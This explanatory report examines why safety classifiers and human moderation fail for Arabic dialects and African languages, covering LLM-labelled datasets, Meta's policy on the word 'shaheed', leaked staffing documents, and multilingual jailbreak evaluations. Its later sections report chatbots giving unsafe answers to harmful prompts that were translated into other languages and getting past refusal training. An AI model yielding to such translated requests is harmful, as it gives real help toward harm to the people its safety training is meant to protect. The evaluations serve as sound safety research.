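Native speakers don't always interpret guidelines the same way either. In *NADI 2024* (2024), an earlier round of the Arabic dialect competition, annotators rated how dialectal a tweet was only if it might be valid in their own country's dialect. Agreement was moderate to substantial, but the Yemeni annotators disagreed over what counted as sound MSA and what counted as ordinary colloquial speech. Recruiting native speakers removes the worst misunderstandings, but real differences of judgement can remain, as the 64% agreement among the Egyptian experts suggests.

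### Labels made by language models

Language models can label far more text than two specialists can. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, used language models to label training data for an Arabic and English safety classifier. They translated English prompts and responses from public safety datasets into Arabic with Google Translate, because language models often refuse to translate unsafe text. A panel drawn from four language models then scored each response from 1 (extremely harmful) to 5 (harmless). After removing some of the many harmless examples, the team had over 468,000 scored pairs.

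The panel scored each pair in only one language, and the team copied the score to the translation. The label therefore stayed the same even if the translation changed the meaning. Three people checked more than 200 translations and gave them an average rating of 4.49 out of 5, so such changes seem to be rare. The worst translation turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion".

| | AraSafe | FanarGuard |
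|---|---|---|
| Size | 12,141 prompts | Over 468,000 prompt and response pairs |
| Source of the Arabic | 110 people, mostly Egyptian and Syrian | Machine translation from English |
| Who labelled it | Two Egyptian specialists | A panel of language models |
| What they labelled | Safe, or one of eight harms | Harmlessness, from 1 to 5 |
| Reported agreement | 97% on safe or harmful | 0.92 (intraclass correlation) |

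AraSafe's method can capture how people phrase harmful requests in Arabic, including some dialect, but it yielded only 83 examples of hate speech and 22 of misinformation. The FanarGuard method yields plenty of examples of each harm and a graded score, so a platform can choose its own threshold. But it can't supply wording that only an Arabic speaker would have used. Machine translation normally produces Modern Standard Arabic, so the training data may contain almost no dialect.

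The intraclass correlation in the table measures how consistently several raters score the same items, with 1 as perfect consistency. A value of 0.92 is very high, but models that have learned from similar text may share the same mistakes. Fatehkia and colleagues also had their panel of models score how well responses fitted Arab social norms, and the models' consistency with one another was 0.85. The team then had three people rate 1,448 answers to culturally sensitive questions. Their consistency with one another was 0.64, and the models' consistency with them averaged only 0.38. The 0.85 comes from different material and describes the panel as a whole, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that models can agree among themselves without agreeing with people.

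The best FanarGuard classifier, which was trained on the panel's scores, came closer to the human raters than the panel did. Its average error against the raters was slightly lower than the raters' error against each other (0.79 points versus 0.80), but its consistency with them was also lower (0.54 versus 0.64). Fatehkia and colleagues' claim that it agreed with the raters better than they agreed with each other is therefore true only of average error. A classifier can keep its average error low by avoiding extreme scores, even if it often misjudges which answers people find offensive.

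RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts, extends the comparison between models and people to 28 languages. Professionals either translated its roughly 1,000 prompts from English or wrote them to suit a particular culture, according to *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024). Mubarak and colleagues summarise its main result as low agreement between models and people on subtle but harmful content. An insult that depends on a local reference would be an example, and people make such remarks mostly in dialect.

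Models agree with human labels more closely on plainer material. GPT-4o labelled AraSafe's prompts as safe or harmful with a macro-F1 of 0.89 against the human labels, but this fell to 0.57 when it classified the type of harm. Its most common errors were labelling privacy violations and miscellaneous harms as safe. GPT-4o and the FanarGuard judges are now old models, and newer ones may match human labels better.

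Training on examples written by a model worked less well. Mubarak and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 12,000 harmful Arabic prompts, added 12,000 harmless questions from an existing collection, and trained small classifiers on the mixture. The best reached a macro-F1 of 0.68 on the real prompts. Judging by its accuracy and recall, it caught about 88% of the harmful prompts but also flagged about a fifth of the harmless ones, so only a third of its flags were right. Since the harmful and harmless training examples came from different sources, the classifier may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's style.

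### Definitions that fail in Arabic

Even an annotator who understands every word has to apply someone else's definition of harm, and a definition written abroad can leave out local norms. Fatehkia and colleagues added their score for social norms because an answer recommending frog meat as a delicacy would pass ordinary safety categories, though it conflicts with dietary rules in many Arabic-speaking societies. They deliberately ignored differences between Arab communities, so their score applies a single standard to the whole region.

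A single standard is hard to defend on political questions. In *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2025) compiled 5,799 questions for testing chatbots. Nearly half were adapted from a Chinese safety test, according to Mubarak and colleagues. Ashraf and Wang's team judged each answer twice, once from a government's viewpoint and once from the opposition's. If the two verdicts differ, better annotators won't produce one correct label, because the disagreement is political.

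The best-documented case of a faulty definition concerns the word *shaheed*. Arabic speakers use it for people who die in war, in an accident, in a terrorist attack or while performing a religious duty, and it is also a personal name. For years, Meta removed any post that used the word for someone on its list of dangerous individuals and organisations. It reasoned that *shaheed* means "martyr", which is a compliment in English, so the post must be praise. It did not apply its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta believed that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

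In 2023 Meta asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, describes posts that the rule would remove. In one, a resident complains about the state of a road named after a listed person, and the road's name includes the title *shaheed*. In another, a human rights defender condemns the execution of a listed person without trial. Such removals also brought severe penalties that could lead to users losing their accounts.

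Reviewers who followed Meta's rule would all have marked the complaint about the road as a violation. They would have agreed with each other, and an audit against the rule would have found no error. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), the company's response to the opinion, confirms that reviewers' decisions help to train its classifiers, so a classifier can learn a bad definition even when every reviewer applies it correctly.

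The *shaheed* case doesn't explain why classifiers do worse on dialect than on MSA, because the word is used in both. Other languages have also borrowed it. A faulty definition like this helps explain why Arabic speakers fare worse than English speakers, while dialect mismatch among annotators is relevant to differences between Arabic speakers.

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word *shaheed* as a violation in itself. Under its proposal, Meta would remove a post that calls a listed person a *shaheed* only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. The usual exceptions would apply even then. The Board also commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after the Hamas attacks of October 2023,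 and only two supported Hamas. But researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, so the study probably understates how often people use the word as praise.

A minority of the Board disagreed with the recommendation. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use *shaheed* to glorify killers, which may help them recruit. Others noted that nobody had good data on either the harm the word causes or the number of wrongful removals, and preferred to err towards safety. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024), a statement from a group that monitors antisemitism online, also warned that a looser rule would let more violent content through.

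Meta had already replaced its ban on "praise" with bans on "glorification" and "unclear references" in December 2023, but it kept removing *shaheed*. After the opinion, it tested the Board's narrower rule on posts from the countries where the word is common. In July 2024 Meta reported that the three signals caught most of the potentially harmful posts and promised to adopt the recommendation in full. The digital rights group SMEX welcomed the end of the blanket ban but criticised Meta's response as vague about how the new rule would work in practice. The Board had also asked for figures on classifier accuracy that outsiders could compare across languages, but Meta declined to collect and share them. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how many wrongful removals the new definition has prevented.

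## The view that companies have not paid for the staff and tools

Rights groups, some researchers and several former Facebook employees blame the missing data and bad labels on spending decisions, because money can buy dialect recordings, native speakers to label them and more reviewers. They argue that companies protect users where advertising revenue is high or where a government might punish the company, rather than where the danger is greatest. In Rest of World's *Facebook is bad at moderating in English. In Arabic, it's a disaster* (2021), a Palestinian digital rights advocate wrote that Facebook "has chosen profit over people". Most of the evidence concerns Facebook and its parent company, Meta, largely because a former employee leaked the company's internal documents, and other platforms may be better or worse.

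### How Facebook divided its resources

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission a large collection of internal reports and staff posts, and news organisations later obtained redacted copies. Platformer's *The tier list* used them to describe how Facebook ranked countries at the end of 2019 for extra protection around elections. Brazil, India and the United States came first and got "war rooms" that monitored the network continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy got most of the same resources, and another 22 countries got less. Everywhere else, Facebook would act only if a moderator escalated a problem. No Arab country was in the top two groups, though a ranking for elections is weak evidence about everyday moderation.

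Facebook also had hate speech classifiers for some languages and not others. Employees wrote that after the company made a country a priority, it typically took a year to build classifiers and improve enforcement. In 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, although it ranked Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk, according to a 2021 Reuters story in TechCentral. Facebook told Reuters that it decided where to deploy AI by market size and an assessment of the country's risks. The use of market size confirms part of the critics' case, but risk is also a measure of need. By the time the story appeared, Facebook said it could detect hate speech in both languages.

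In one of the documents, from May 2019, an employee wrote that spending on outside reviewers was over budget and that Facebook would have to reduce their capacity for the rest of the year, partly by not replacing people who left. NZ Herald reports that the company decided in 2019 to rely more on AI and spend less on human moderation. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) cites the documents as showing that only 13% of the staff hours Facebook spent on misinformation went to areas outside the United States. More than 90% of its monthly users lived outside the US and Canada.

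Miranda Sissons, then Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended the ranking of countries by telling Platformer that it followed United Nations principles for business. Under those principles, companies should weigh the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. Any company with a limited staff has to rank countries somehow. But Facebook didn't publish its criteria or let outsiders review them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much market size counted.

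### Who reviews Arabic posts

Arabic was Facebook's third most common language in 2021, and the company had many Arabic-speaking reviewers but lacked them for particular dialects. An employee wrote that reviewers from Yemen, Libya and the Gulf states are "either missing or have very low representation." Iraq had the region's highest volume of reported hate speech, but hardly any reviewers knew Iraqi Arabic.

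Dawn's *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* (2021), an Associated Press story about the same documents, describes how this came about. Facebook left most reviewing to outsourcing firms, which didn't sponsor work visas for their Arabic teams and so hired locally, mostly Moroccans. The Casablanca office claimed in a survey that it could handle "every dialect". But in one case, reviewers wrongly flagged a set of Egyptian posts 90% of the time. An employee objected that the reviewers should not be handling posts from outside North Africa, but said this was common. Contractors in Ireland complained that they had to use Google Translate because Facebook didn't assign posts by the languages they knew.

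The story also says that reviewers flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* attributes the same figure to Facebook's algorithms, which would make it evidence about classifiers rather than staff. Either way, it probably means that 77% of flags were wrong, since flagging three-quarters of all harmless Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic posts from the site. That is less damning than it looks, because if 1% of posts broke the rules, a false positive rate of about 3% would be enough to produce it.

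Interviews with moderators broadly support the leaked documents. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a study for the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with six current and former Arabic moderators, six people who had worked on policy, safety or research at large platforms, and two digital rights advocates. Moderators for both Meta and TikTok said they received posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect. One said that knowledge of dialects had not been a hiring criterion at first, and blamed most errors on a poor understanding of the language.

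The firms test candidates for dialect. But in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a later comparison of four languages by Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), moderators described the test as easy to pass. They also said that interviewers asked few or no questions about whether candidates understood the region. Some had answered advertisements for customer service or data annotation and learned only in training that the job was content moderation.

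TikTok put more effort into local rules than Meta did, but its moderators still struggled with dialects. It divided the Arab world into three regions, later two, each with its own policies and list of slurs. A moderator might have to remember that a woman in short sleeves was acceptable in a video from Tunisia but not in one from the Gulf. Meta kept a list of slurs for each country but otherwise applied the same policies everywhere. A former policy employee at a company with a global policy told Elswah that it was simpler to apply the strictest rule from a major market, such as Europe, to everyone. This supports the critics' claim about regulation, although other interviewees said global rules also helped companies resist governments that wanted to silence their critics.

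The moderators in Elswah's study earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, plus a bonus of up to $100. At $600 a month, wages for 100 more moderators would total $720,000 a year, a small sum for Meta even if the outsourcing firm charged several times that. But to hire Yemeni and Libyan speakers, the firms would also have to sponsor visas, allow remote work or open offices in countries with recent wars.

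Workload and turnover reduce the value of whatever dialect knowledge moderators have. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or lose income. In an eight-hour shift with a one-hour break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per item, which is little time to look up an unfamiliar phrase. Several moderators in the 2024 study had suffered anxiety, depression or insomnia, and some needed medication even after leaving. Their replacements take a long time to learn the policies. Moderators said they would have stayed for better pay, hours and psychological support. Six people are too few to show how common these conditions are, but their accounts of dialect mismatch agree with what Facebook's own employees wrote several years earlier.

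### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The most detailed outside review covers Meta's moderation during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. After the Oversight Board asked for an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR's 2022 report draws on internal data, individual cases, and interviews with Meta staff and people affected.

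Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Its software therefore detected far more potentially violating posts in Arabic, and Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user. In Hebrew, the larger problem was that harmful content stayed up. BSR attributed this mostly to the lack of a classifier and to the loss of Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting.

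This comparison complicates the claim that spending follows markets. The Associated Press describes Israel as a lucrative source of advertising revenue and the only Middle Eastern country where Facebook had a national office, but the classifier was for Arabic. BSR linked the higher detection rate partly to US law on terrorist organisations, since the official lists focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Legal pressure may therefore explain Meta's priorities better than revenue does. Meta had plenty of automated enforcement for Arabic but may have had too few reviewers who could tell when it was wrong.

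BSR listed two possible causes of wrongful removals that Meta should investigate: the Arabic classifiers might make more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and posts might not have reached reviewers who understood the dialect. Staff said that Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers when the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days. But nobody knew what share of posts in each language broke the rules, and Meta's data was not good enough for BSR to publish. After the report came out, Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now said "we have the receipts to prove" that Meta's censorship was biased. BSR had found unintentional bias, but no sign that Meta meant to treat any group worse.

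### How a reviewer's mistakes reach the classifier

BSR considered the Arabic classifiers likely to be less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because their training data came from reviewers' decisions and probably reproduced the reviewers' mistakes. When a classifier flags a post, a reviewer confirms or clears it, and the company adds that decision to the data used to train the next version. Elswah and colleagues report that, as moderation becomes more automated, outsourcing firms also increasingly assign moderators to label data directly for keyword filters and language models.

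Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 Iraqi posts, of which 300 break the rules. A reviewer who knows Iraqi Arabic clears the other 700, and the next version learns from those corrections. A reviewer who doesn't know it might confirm the 300 and half of the 700 as well. The training data then gains 650 examples of "violations", of which 54% are harmless. The classifier also looks better than it is, because the reviewer's decisions put the share of correct flags at 65% instead of 30%. A manager who saw only those decisions would see no reason to hire a reviewer who knows Iraqi Arabic.

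A classifier that doesn't recognise Iraqi insults will flag few of them, so few enter the training data and the next version does no better. User reports could supply the missing examples, but only if the company has a reviewer who reads Iraqi Arabic. Facebook had this problem in Afghanistan, where in early 2021 it had no list of slurs and code words in Dari or Pashto and so couldn't build filters for the worst posts.

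The engineers who build the classifiers may not notice such gaps either. Former employees of several companies told Elswah that their language technology teams didn't require members to know the languages they worked on. Content creators in North Africa noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which Arabic speakers use in prayer and to express joy. A researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody present when the model was trained had known enough to object.

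Each step of this account is plausible, but the evidence is mostly BSR's judgement and the recollections of people in the industry. Nobody has published a comparison of classifiers trained on decisions from well-matched and badly matched reviewers.

### Moderator numbers

Facebook said in 2021 that it had 15,000 moderators and that native speakers reviewed content in more than 70 languages. It declined to tell Reuters whether it required a minimum number for any language. In 2018 it had promised to recruit 100 native speakers for Myanmar, but it never disclosed how many moderators it hired or which of the country's languages they spoke.

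The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderation staff they have for each official EU language. These languages include Maltese, which developed from Arabic and has about half a million speakers, but not Arabic. A platform could volunteer a figure for Arabic, but a single total would not show whether any of those moderators understood Sudanese or Iraqi Arabic.

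### Meta's promises since 2022

Of BSR's 21 recommendations, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part, agreed to study six more, and rejected one. It said it was already exploring ways to send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect, and was considering hiring reviewers who spoke a wider range of dialects. It also made the scarcity argument, saying that accurate classifiers were harder to maintain for less widely spoken languages because training them takes large amounts of data.

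In documents that date from before May 2021, Meta employees recommended restricting reviewers to dialects they knew. After reviewing two years of data, Meta (2023) concluded that routing posts by dialect would make its moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise. It warned that this would take time because it required a fundamental change to its systems. The work was still under way when Meta (2024) was published. According to Meta (2025), the company's final update, the system began operating in November 2024, at least three and a half years after the employees' recommendation.

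| BSR's recommendation | Progress Meta reported | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Improve routing of Arabic posts by dialect or region | Began in November 2024 | Very little: the final update gives no error rates |
| Work out the staff needed for crises in Arabic and Hebrew | Complete in 2024 | Very little: the updates give no headcounts |
| Consider a dialect-specific Arabic classifier | Complete in 2023 | Very little: Meta described only a plan to recognise dialects |
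| Continue work on Hebrew classifiers | Launched by September 2022 | Whether hostile posts stay up, but not how the classifier scores them |
| Vet new words for hashtag blocklists | In place by September 2022 | Whether a search for a hashtag returns results |
| Publish key parts of reviewers' internal guidance | Declined in 2023 | The public rules only |

The dialect-specific classifier Meta planned would recognise which dialect a post is in. This would help send the post to the right reviewer, but the classifier would not judge whether the post is harmful. It would also make mistakes, particularly on short posts that mix dialect with Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

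Meta's final count has a similar problem, because Meta says it "fully implemented" 16 of the 21 recommendations but defines "complete" to include partial implementation. The 16 include the recommendation on crisis staffing, which Meta had only ever agreed to carry out in part.

Meta also ended two other projects. It stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for penalties because it gave other work priority. It also gave up on tracking how common attacks on particular groups are, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, and cited limited resources and capacity. Meta's explanations are some of the clearest recent evidence for the critics' view because they come from the company itself, though neither project concerned dialects.

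Rights groups remained dissatisfied. In *Israel and Palestine*, a statement published two years after the review, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called Meta's response insufficient, particularly on hostile speech in Hebrew. Paul (2024) reported in *Israel/OPT* that Meta had a system for evaluating its moderation of Arabic but none for Hebrew. Meta therefore appears to have the Arabic accuracy figures that critics want, and could publish them by dialect if its system records dialect.

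### Replacing reviewers with AI

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI, built on large language models, would take over more of its enforcement and that it would rely less on outside vendors, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). These vendors have long employed most of its reviewers. RTÉ reports that Meta expects the change to take several years and will keep some human reviewers. The announcement came only 16 months after Meta had started sending Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect.

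Meta says its new systems consistently outperform its existing methods, for example at spotting scams, celebrity impersonation and adult sexual solicitation. Detecting these depends less on dialect than detecting hate speech or threats does. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta promises to switch only after a model has done better than the existing system in all of its tests. That is a sensible rule, but an improvement in Arabic as a whole could hide a decline in Yemeni Arabic unless the tests measure that dialect separately.

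Meta also says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. This may help speakers of languages that Meta had not covered. It matters less for Arabic speakers, because Arabic already had classifiers in 2021 and the 98% figure counts languages, not dialects.

Replacing reviewers with a model could help dialect speakers. A model that understands Iraqi Arabic would make fewer mistakes than a Moroccan reviewer who doesn't, and it would spare people some of the graphic material that made moderators ill. But a company still needs people who know a dialect to check whether its model understands it, decide appeals and label new slang. If Meta makes its cuts by language rather than dialect, it could lose its only Libyan reviewers and still have plenty of people on the Arabic team.

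### Staffing figures and cause

Even complete staffing figures would not show that understaffing causes the errors. A dialect with few users usually has few reviewers and little text for training a classifier, so dialects with fewer reviewers would have more errors even if the lack of text caused them all. A comparison across dialects could also hide an effect of understaffing, because companies often hire after a disaster. Facebook increased its staff in vulnerable countries after UN investigators criticised its role in Myanmar, so better-staffed languages may be the ones with the worst problems.

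No amount of hiring would prevent some errors, such as the removals under Meta's old rule on *shaheed*. Preventing them takes a change of policy, which costs little compared with employing more staff.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead relies mainly on human moderators and assigns them content in their native language, with attention to each country's context. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied. But it has only three million users, and people who choose a small local forum may behave differently from those on Facebook.

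Meta could test the staffing explanation much better with its own records. When it introduced dialect routing in November 2024, it changed which reviewers saw a post without necessarily changing the rules. Native speakers could recheck a random sample of decisions from before and after the change, dialect by dialect. If errors fell most in the dialects that reviewers had previously misunderstood, that would be good evidence that assigning posts to the wrong reviewers had caused those errors. Engineers could then train one classifier on the older decisions and another on an equal number of the newer ones, and test both on the same posts. Meta's two-year internal review may already partly answer this question, but the company has published only the review's conclusion.

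## The view that capable multilingual models remove most of the gap

Collecting more data, improving labels and adding staff all have to be done separately for each dialect. Supporters of this view expect better general models to make much of that work unnecessary. They argue that if a model can apply what it has learned about threats in English to a threat in Arabic, each improvement to the model will protect speakers of all the languages it handles. Bansal and Mishra (2025) make this case for safety classifiers in *CREST* and call for universal filters in place of language-specific ones.

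### How safety can transfer between languages

XLM-R, the model that Bansal and Mishra started from, was trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. It uses the same weights for all of them, so training tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar rows of numbers, even when they share no words. If the row *h* for an Arabic threat is close to the row for its English translation, a classification layer trained on labelled English and no labelled Arabic will give both a similar score, because it applies the same *w* and *b* to each.

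The match is imperfect because script, vocabulary and grammar also affect the numbers, so related languages get more similar numbers. Bansal and Mishra, of the AI security company Repello AI, used this to decide which languages to train on. They translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, averaged XLM-R's numbers for each language and sorted the averages into eight clusters. From each cluster they took one or two languages with plenty of data, making 13 in all, including English and Arabic. They then machine-translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained two filters on the result, the larger with 560 million parameters.

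The larger filter did almost as well in languages for which it had no labelled examples. Its average F1 over six tests was 0.86 in English and between 0.83 and 0.86 in 11 such languages, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese. Training on even a distant language was useful. A filter trained only on Chinese scored 0.83 on a group of languages related to Hindi, compared with 0.86 for one trained on Hindi.

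Labelled data in the target language also added little. On Sindhi, a filter trained on Hindi scored 0.861 and one trained on Sindhi scored 0.856. On Assamese, the filter trained on Assamese scored slightly higher, 0.847 to 0.839. If the same held for Arabic dialects, labelling dialect data would be a poor use of money.

The Sindhi and Assamese training and test examples were machine-translated from English. They contained nothing that only a Sindhi or Assamese speaker would have written, so training on them could hardly have shown the value of local data. On other material, the larger filter scored 0.82 on IndicSafe, a collection with safety labels from the region, but only 0.57 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, which Bansal and Mishra describe as naturally collected. The Arabic training data was also machine-translated, so it was probably almost all Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

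The filter may also raise too many false alarms. It had an F1 score of 0.93 on MultiJail, a set of prompts in ten languages, but the set is supposed to contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged every message would get a perfect score. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look dangerous, the filter scored 0.70.

### Chatbots that are least safe in English

Transfer also matters for the chatbots behind the filters, since developers train them to refuse harmful requests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, is the largest study of how well that training carries over. It tested 16 models on MultiJail's 315 prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Most models ran at four levels of output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and each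 configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses as safe or unsafe. Two people who checked a sample of 300 agreed with its grades 93% and 97% of the time.

A raw failure rate mixes up several causes, so Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. Examiners use it to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. If equally able students find one question much harder in French than in English, the French version of that question probably has a problem. Here the chatbots are the students and the harmful prompts are the questions:

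P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the language's overall difficulty is γ, and τ is any extra difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

In an invented case where α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 0, the chance of a safe response in English is σ(3), or 95%. In a language where γ is 0.5, the chance falls to 92% for every prompt of this kind. If one of these prompts also has a τ of 2 in that language, its chance falls to 62%. That one prompt would barely change an average over hundreds of prompts.

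The responses alone can't separate γ from τ, because making a whole language harder has the same effect as making every prompt in it harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all the languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ were small unless the data clearly showed otherwise.

Several results support the transfer view. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others, which suggests that refusal depends mostly on one shared mechanism. Safety in a new language was also fairly predictable. When fitted to nine languages and tested on the tenth, the researchers' formula ranked a safe response above an unsafe one about 87% of the time, compared with 70% for a prediction from each model's average safety and 50% for guessing.

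The most surprising result was that 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in any other language:

| Family | Configurations | Least safe in English | Unsafe responses, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 16 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% |
| Claude | 5 | 2 | 2.3–4.4% |
| GPT | 12 | 0 | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini | 24 | 0 | 3.5–11.8% |

Sixteen of the 22 configurations that were least safe in English are versions of Grok. Without them, 6 of the remaining 45 were least safe in English. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as most researchers would have expected. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but eight Grok configurations had left that group and eight GPT ones had joined it. Which models do worst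 in English therefore depends partly on the test.

These results show that low-resource languages don't always get the worst protection. They are weaker evidence that safety transfers well. Perfect transfer would make a model equally safe in every language, but Grok's rates in English and Bengali differ by ten points. Zhang and colleagues don't know the cause. Prompts first written in English may work best in English, though the researchers think this is unlikely because only some model families showed the pattern.

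### Translation errors and the Arabic results

Poor translation explained very little of the prompt-specific gap. The correlation between translation quality and τ was about −0.10, so translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. The number of tokens in a prompt was also almost unrelated to τ, which is another reason to doubt that tokenisation causes much of the gap.

Bad translations did matter for individual prompts. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found notable problems in 11% of them. In the Bengali version of one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and GPT-5.2 graded 57% of the responses as unsafe, presumably because the mistranslated prompt gave the chatbots no reason to refuse. The native speakers also examined 30 perfect translations with an unusually large gap and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch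 in 12 of them, such as a reference to American social security numbers.

Arabic did comparatively well. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were clearly harder than the general effect of the language would explain, as were 34% in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages, including Arabic. Arabic's pattern of difficult prompts was also more like those of Chinese and Italian than those of Bengali, Swahili or Javanese.

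But the study can't show how Moroccan or Iraqi users fare. The prompts were written translations into standard varieties, so they tested neither dialect nor speech. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the prompts as mostly harmless, yet refusing one of those still counted as safe. The study measured chatbots' responses, not the separate classifiers a company may put in front of them. Many of the models were small and are now old, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

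### What the developers report

Newer models aren't always safer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, which beat its predecessor on most capability tests, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. General progress can help speakers of every language, but only if developers improve safety along with capability.

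Overall figures also don't show whether Arabic speakers benefit as much as English speakers. Anthropic acknowledges that output quality varies by language. Its card has a section on multilingual capability, but the headings in its safety chapter divide the results by type of harm and length of conversation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for a model that Google has since replaced, includes a multilingual safety test. The result differed from the previous model's by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it combines several languages, so a decline in Arabic could go unnoticed.

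### Safety filters in African languages

African languages are a harder test of transfer because many of them have little text online. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) built its test material from questions by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question. Other language models wrote two conversations per question, one in which a chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke them. The team machine-translated everything into ten African languages and discarded the poorer translations.

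Abdullahi and colleagues asked 15 models to spot the violations, first with everything in English, then with only the conversation in an African language, and finally with the policy in that language too. Eight of the 15 appear below:

| Model | All in English, F1 | Conversation in African language, F1 | Both in African language, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B (filter) | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
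| Llama Guard 3 8B (filter) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (filter) | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| PolyGuard 7B (filter) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (filter) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (filter) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B (general) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Fourteen of the 15 models did best in English. The exception, PolyGuard, did slightly better in African languages but was among the weakest in English. DeepSeek, the largest model in the test, had the highest score when everything was in an African language, as the transfer view would predict, but it still scored almost 18 points lower than in English. Size alone was not enough, since the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored far below the 20-billion one when the policy was also in an African language.

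Part of the fall may come from translation. Before filtering, the average quality score for translated policies was 43% in Igbo and 54% in Yoruba, well below the scores for the conversations. Six of the seven general models did better when the policy stayed in English. A company could therefore write its rules in English and apply them to messages in other languages, though that wouldn't help if the rules missed a local form of harm.

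The English scores may also overstate how well some models perform. Llama and Qwen models wrote the conversations, which may have made the material unusually easy for related models among those tested. Filters with fixed categories were instead at a disadvantage, because the right answer depended on a policy they were not designed to apply. Gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, classifies text against whatever policy the user supplies, according to OpenAI's *Technical report*.

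Qwen3Guard is multilingual and one of the newer open filters, yet its score still fell from 0.64 to 0.42. Developers also tend to count languages rather than dialects. Bansal and Mishra list 8 languages for Llama Guard 3, 17 for PolyGuard and 100 for their own filter, with a single entry for Arabic.

### When a bad answer looks like a refusal

A chatbot can avoid giving harmful help simply because it writes the language badly. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, examined this in ten African languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Wolof. Grok 3 generated harmful and harmless prompts for situations in particular countries. Google Translate converted them, and native speakers checked both the translations and the labels. GPT-5.6 Sol then graded chatbots' responses separately for safety and for the quality of the language:

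| Chatbot | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
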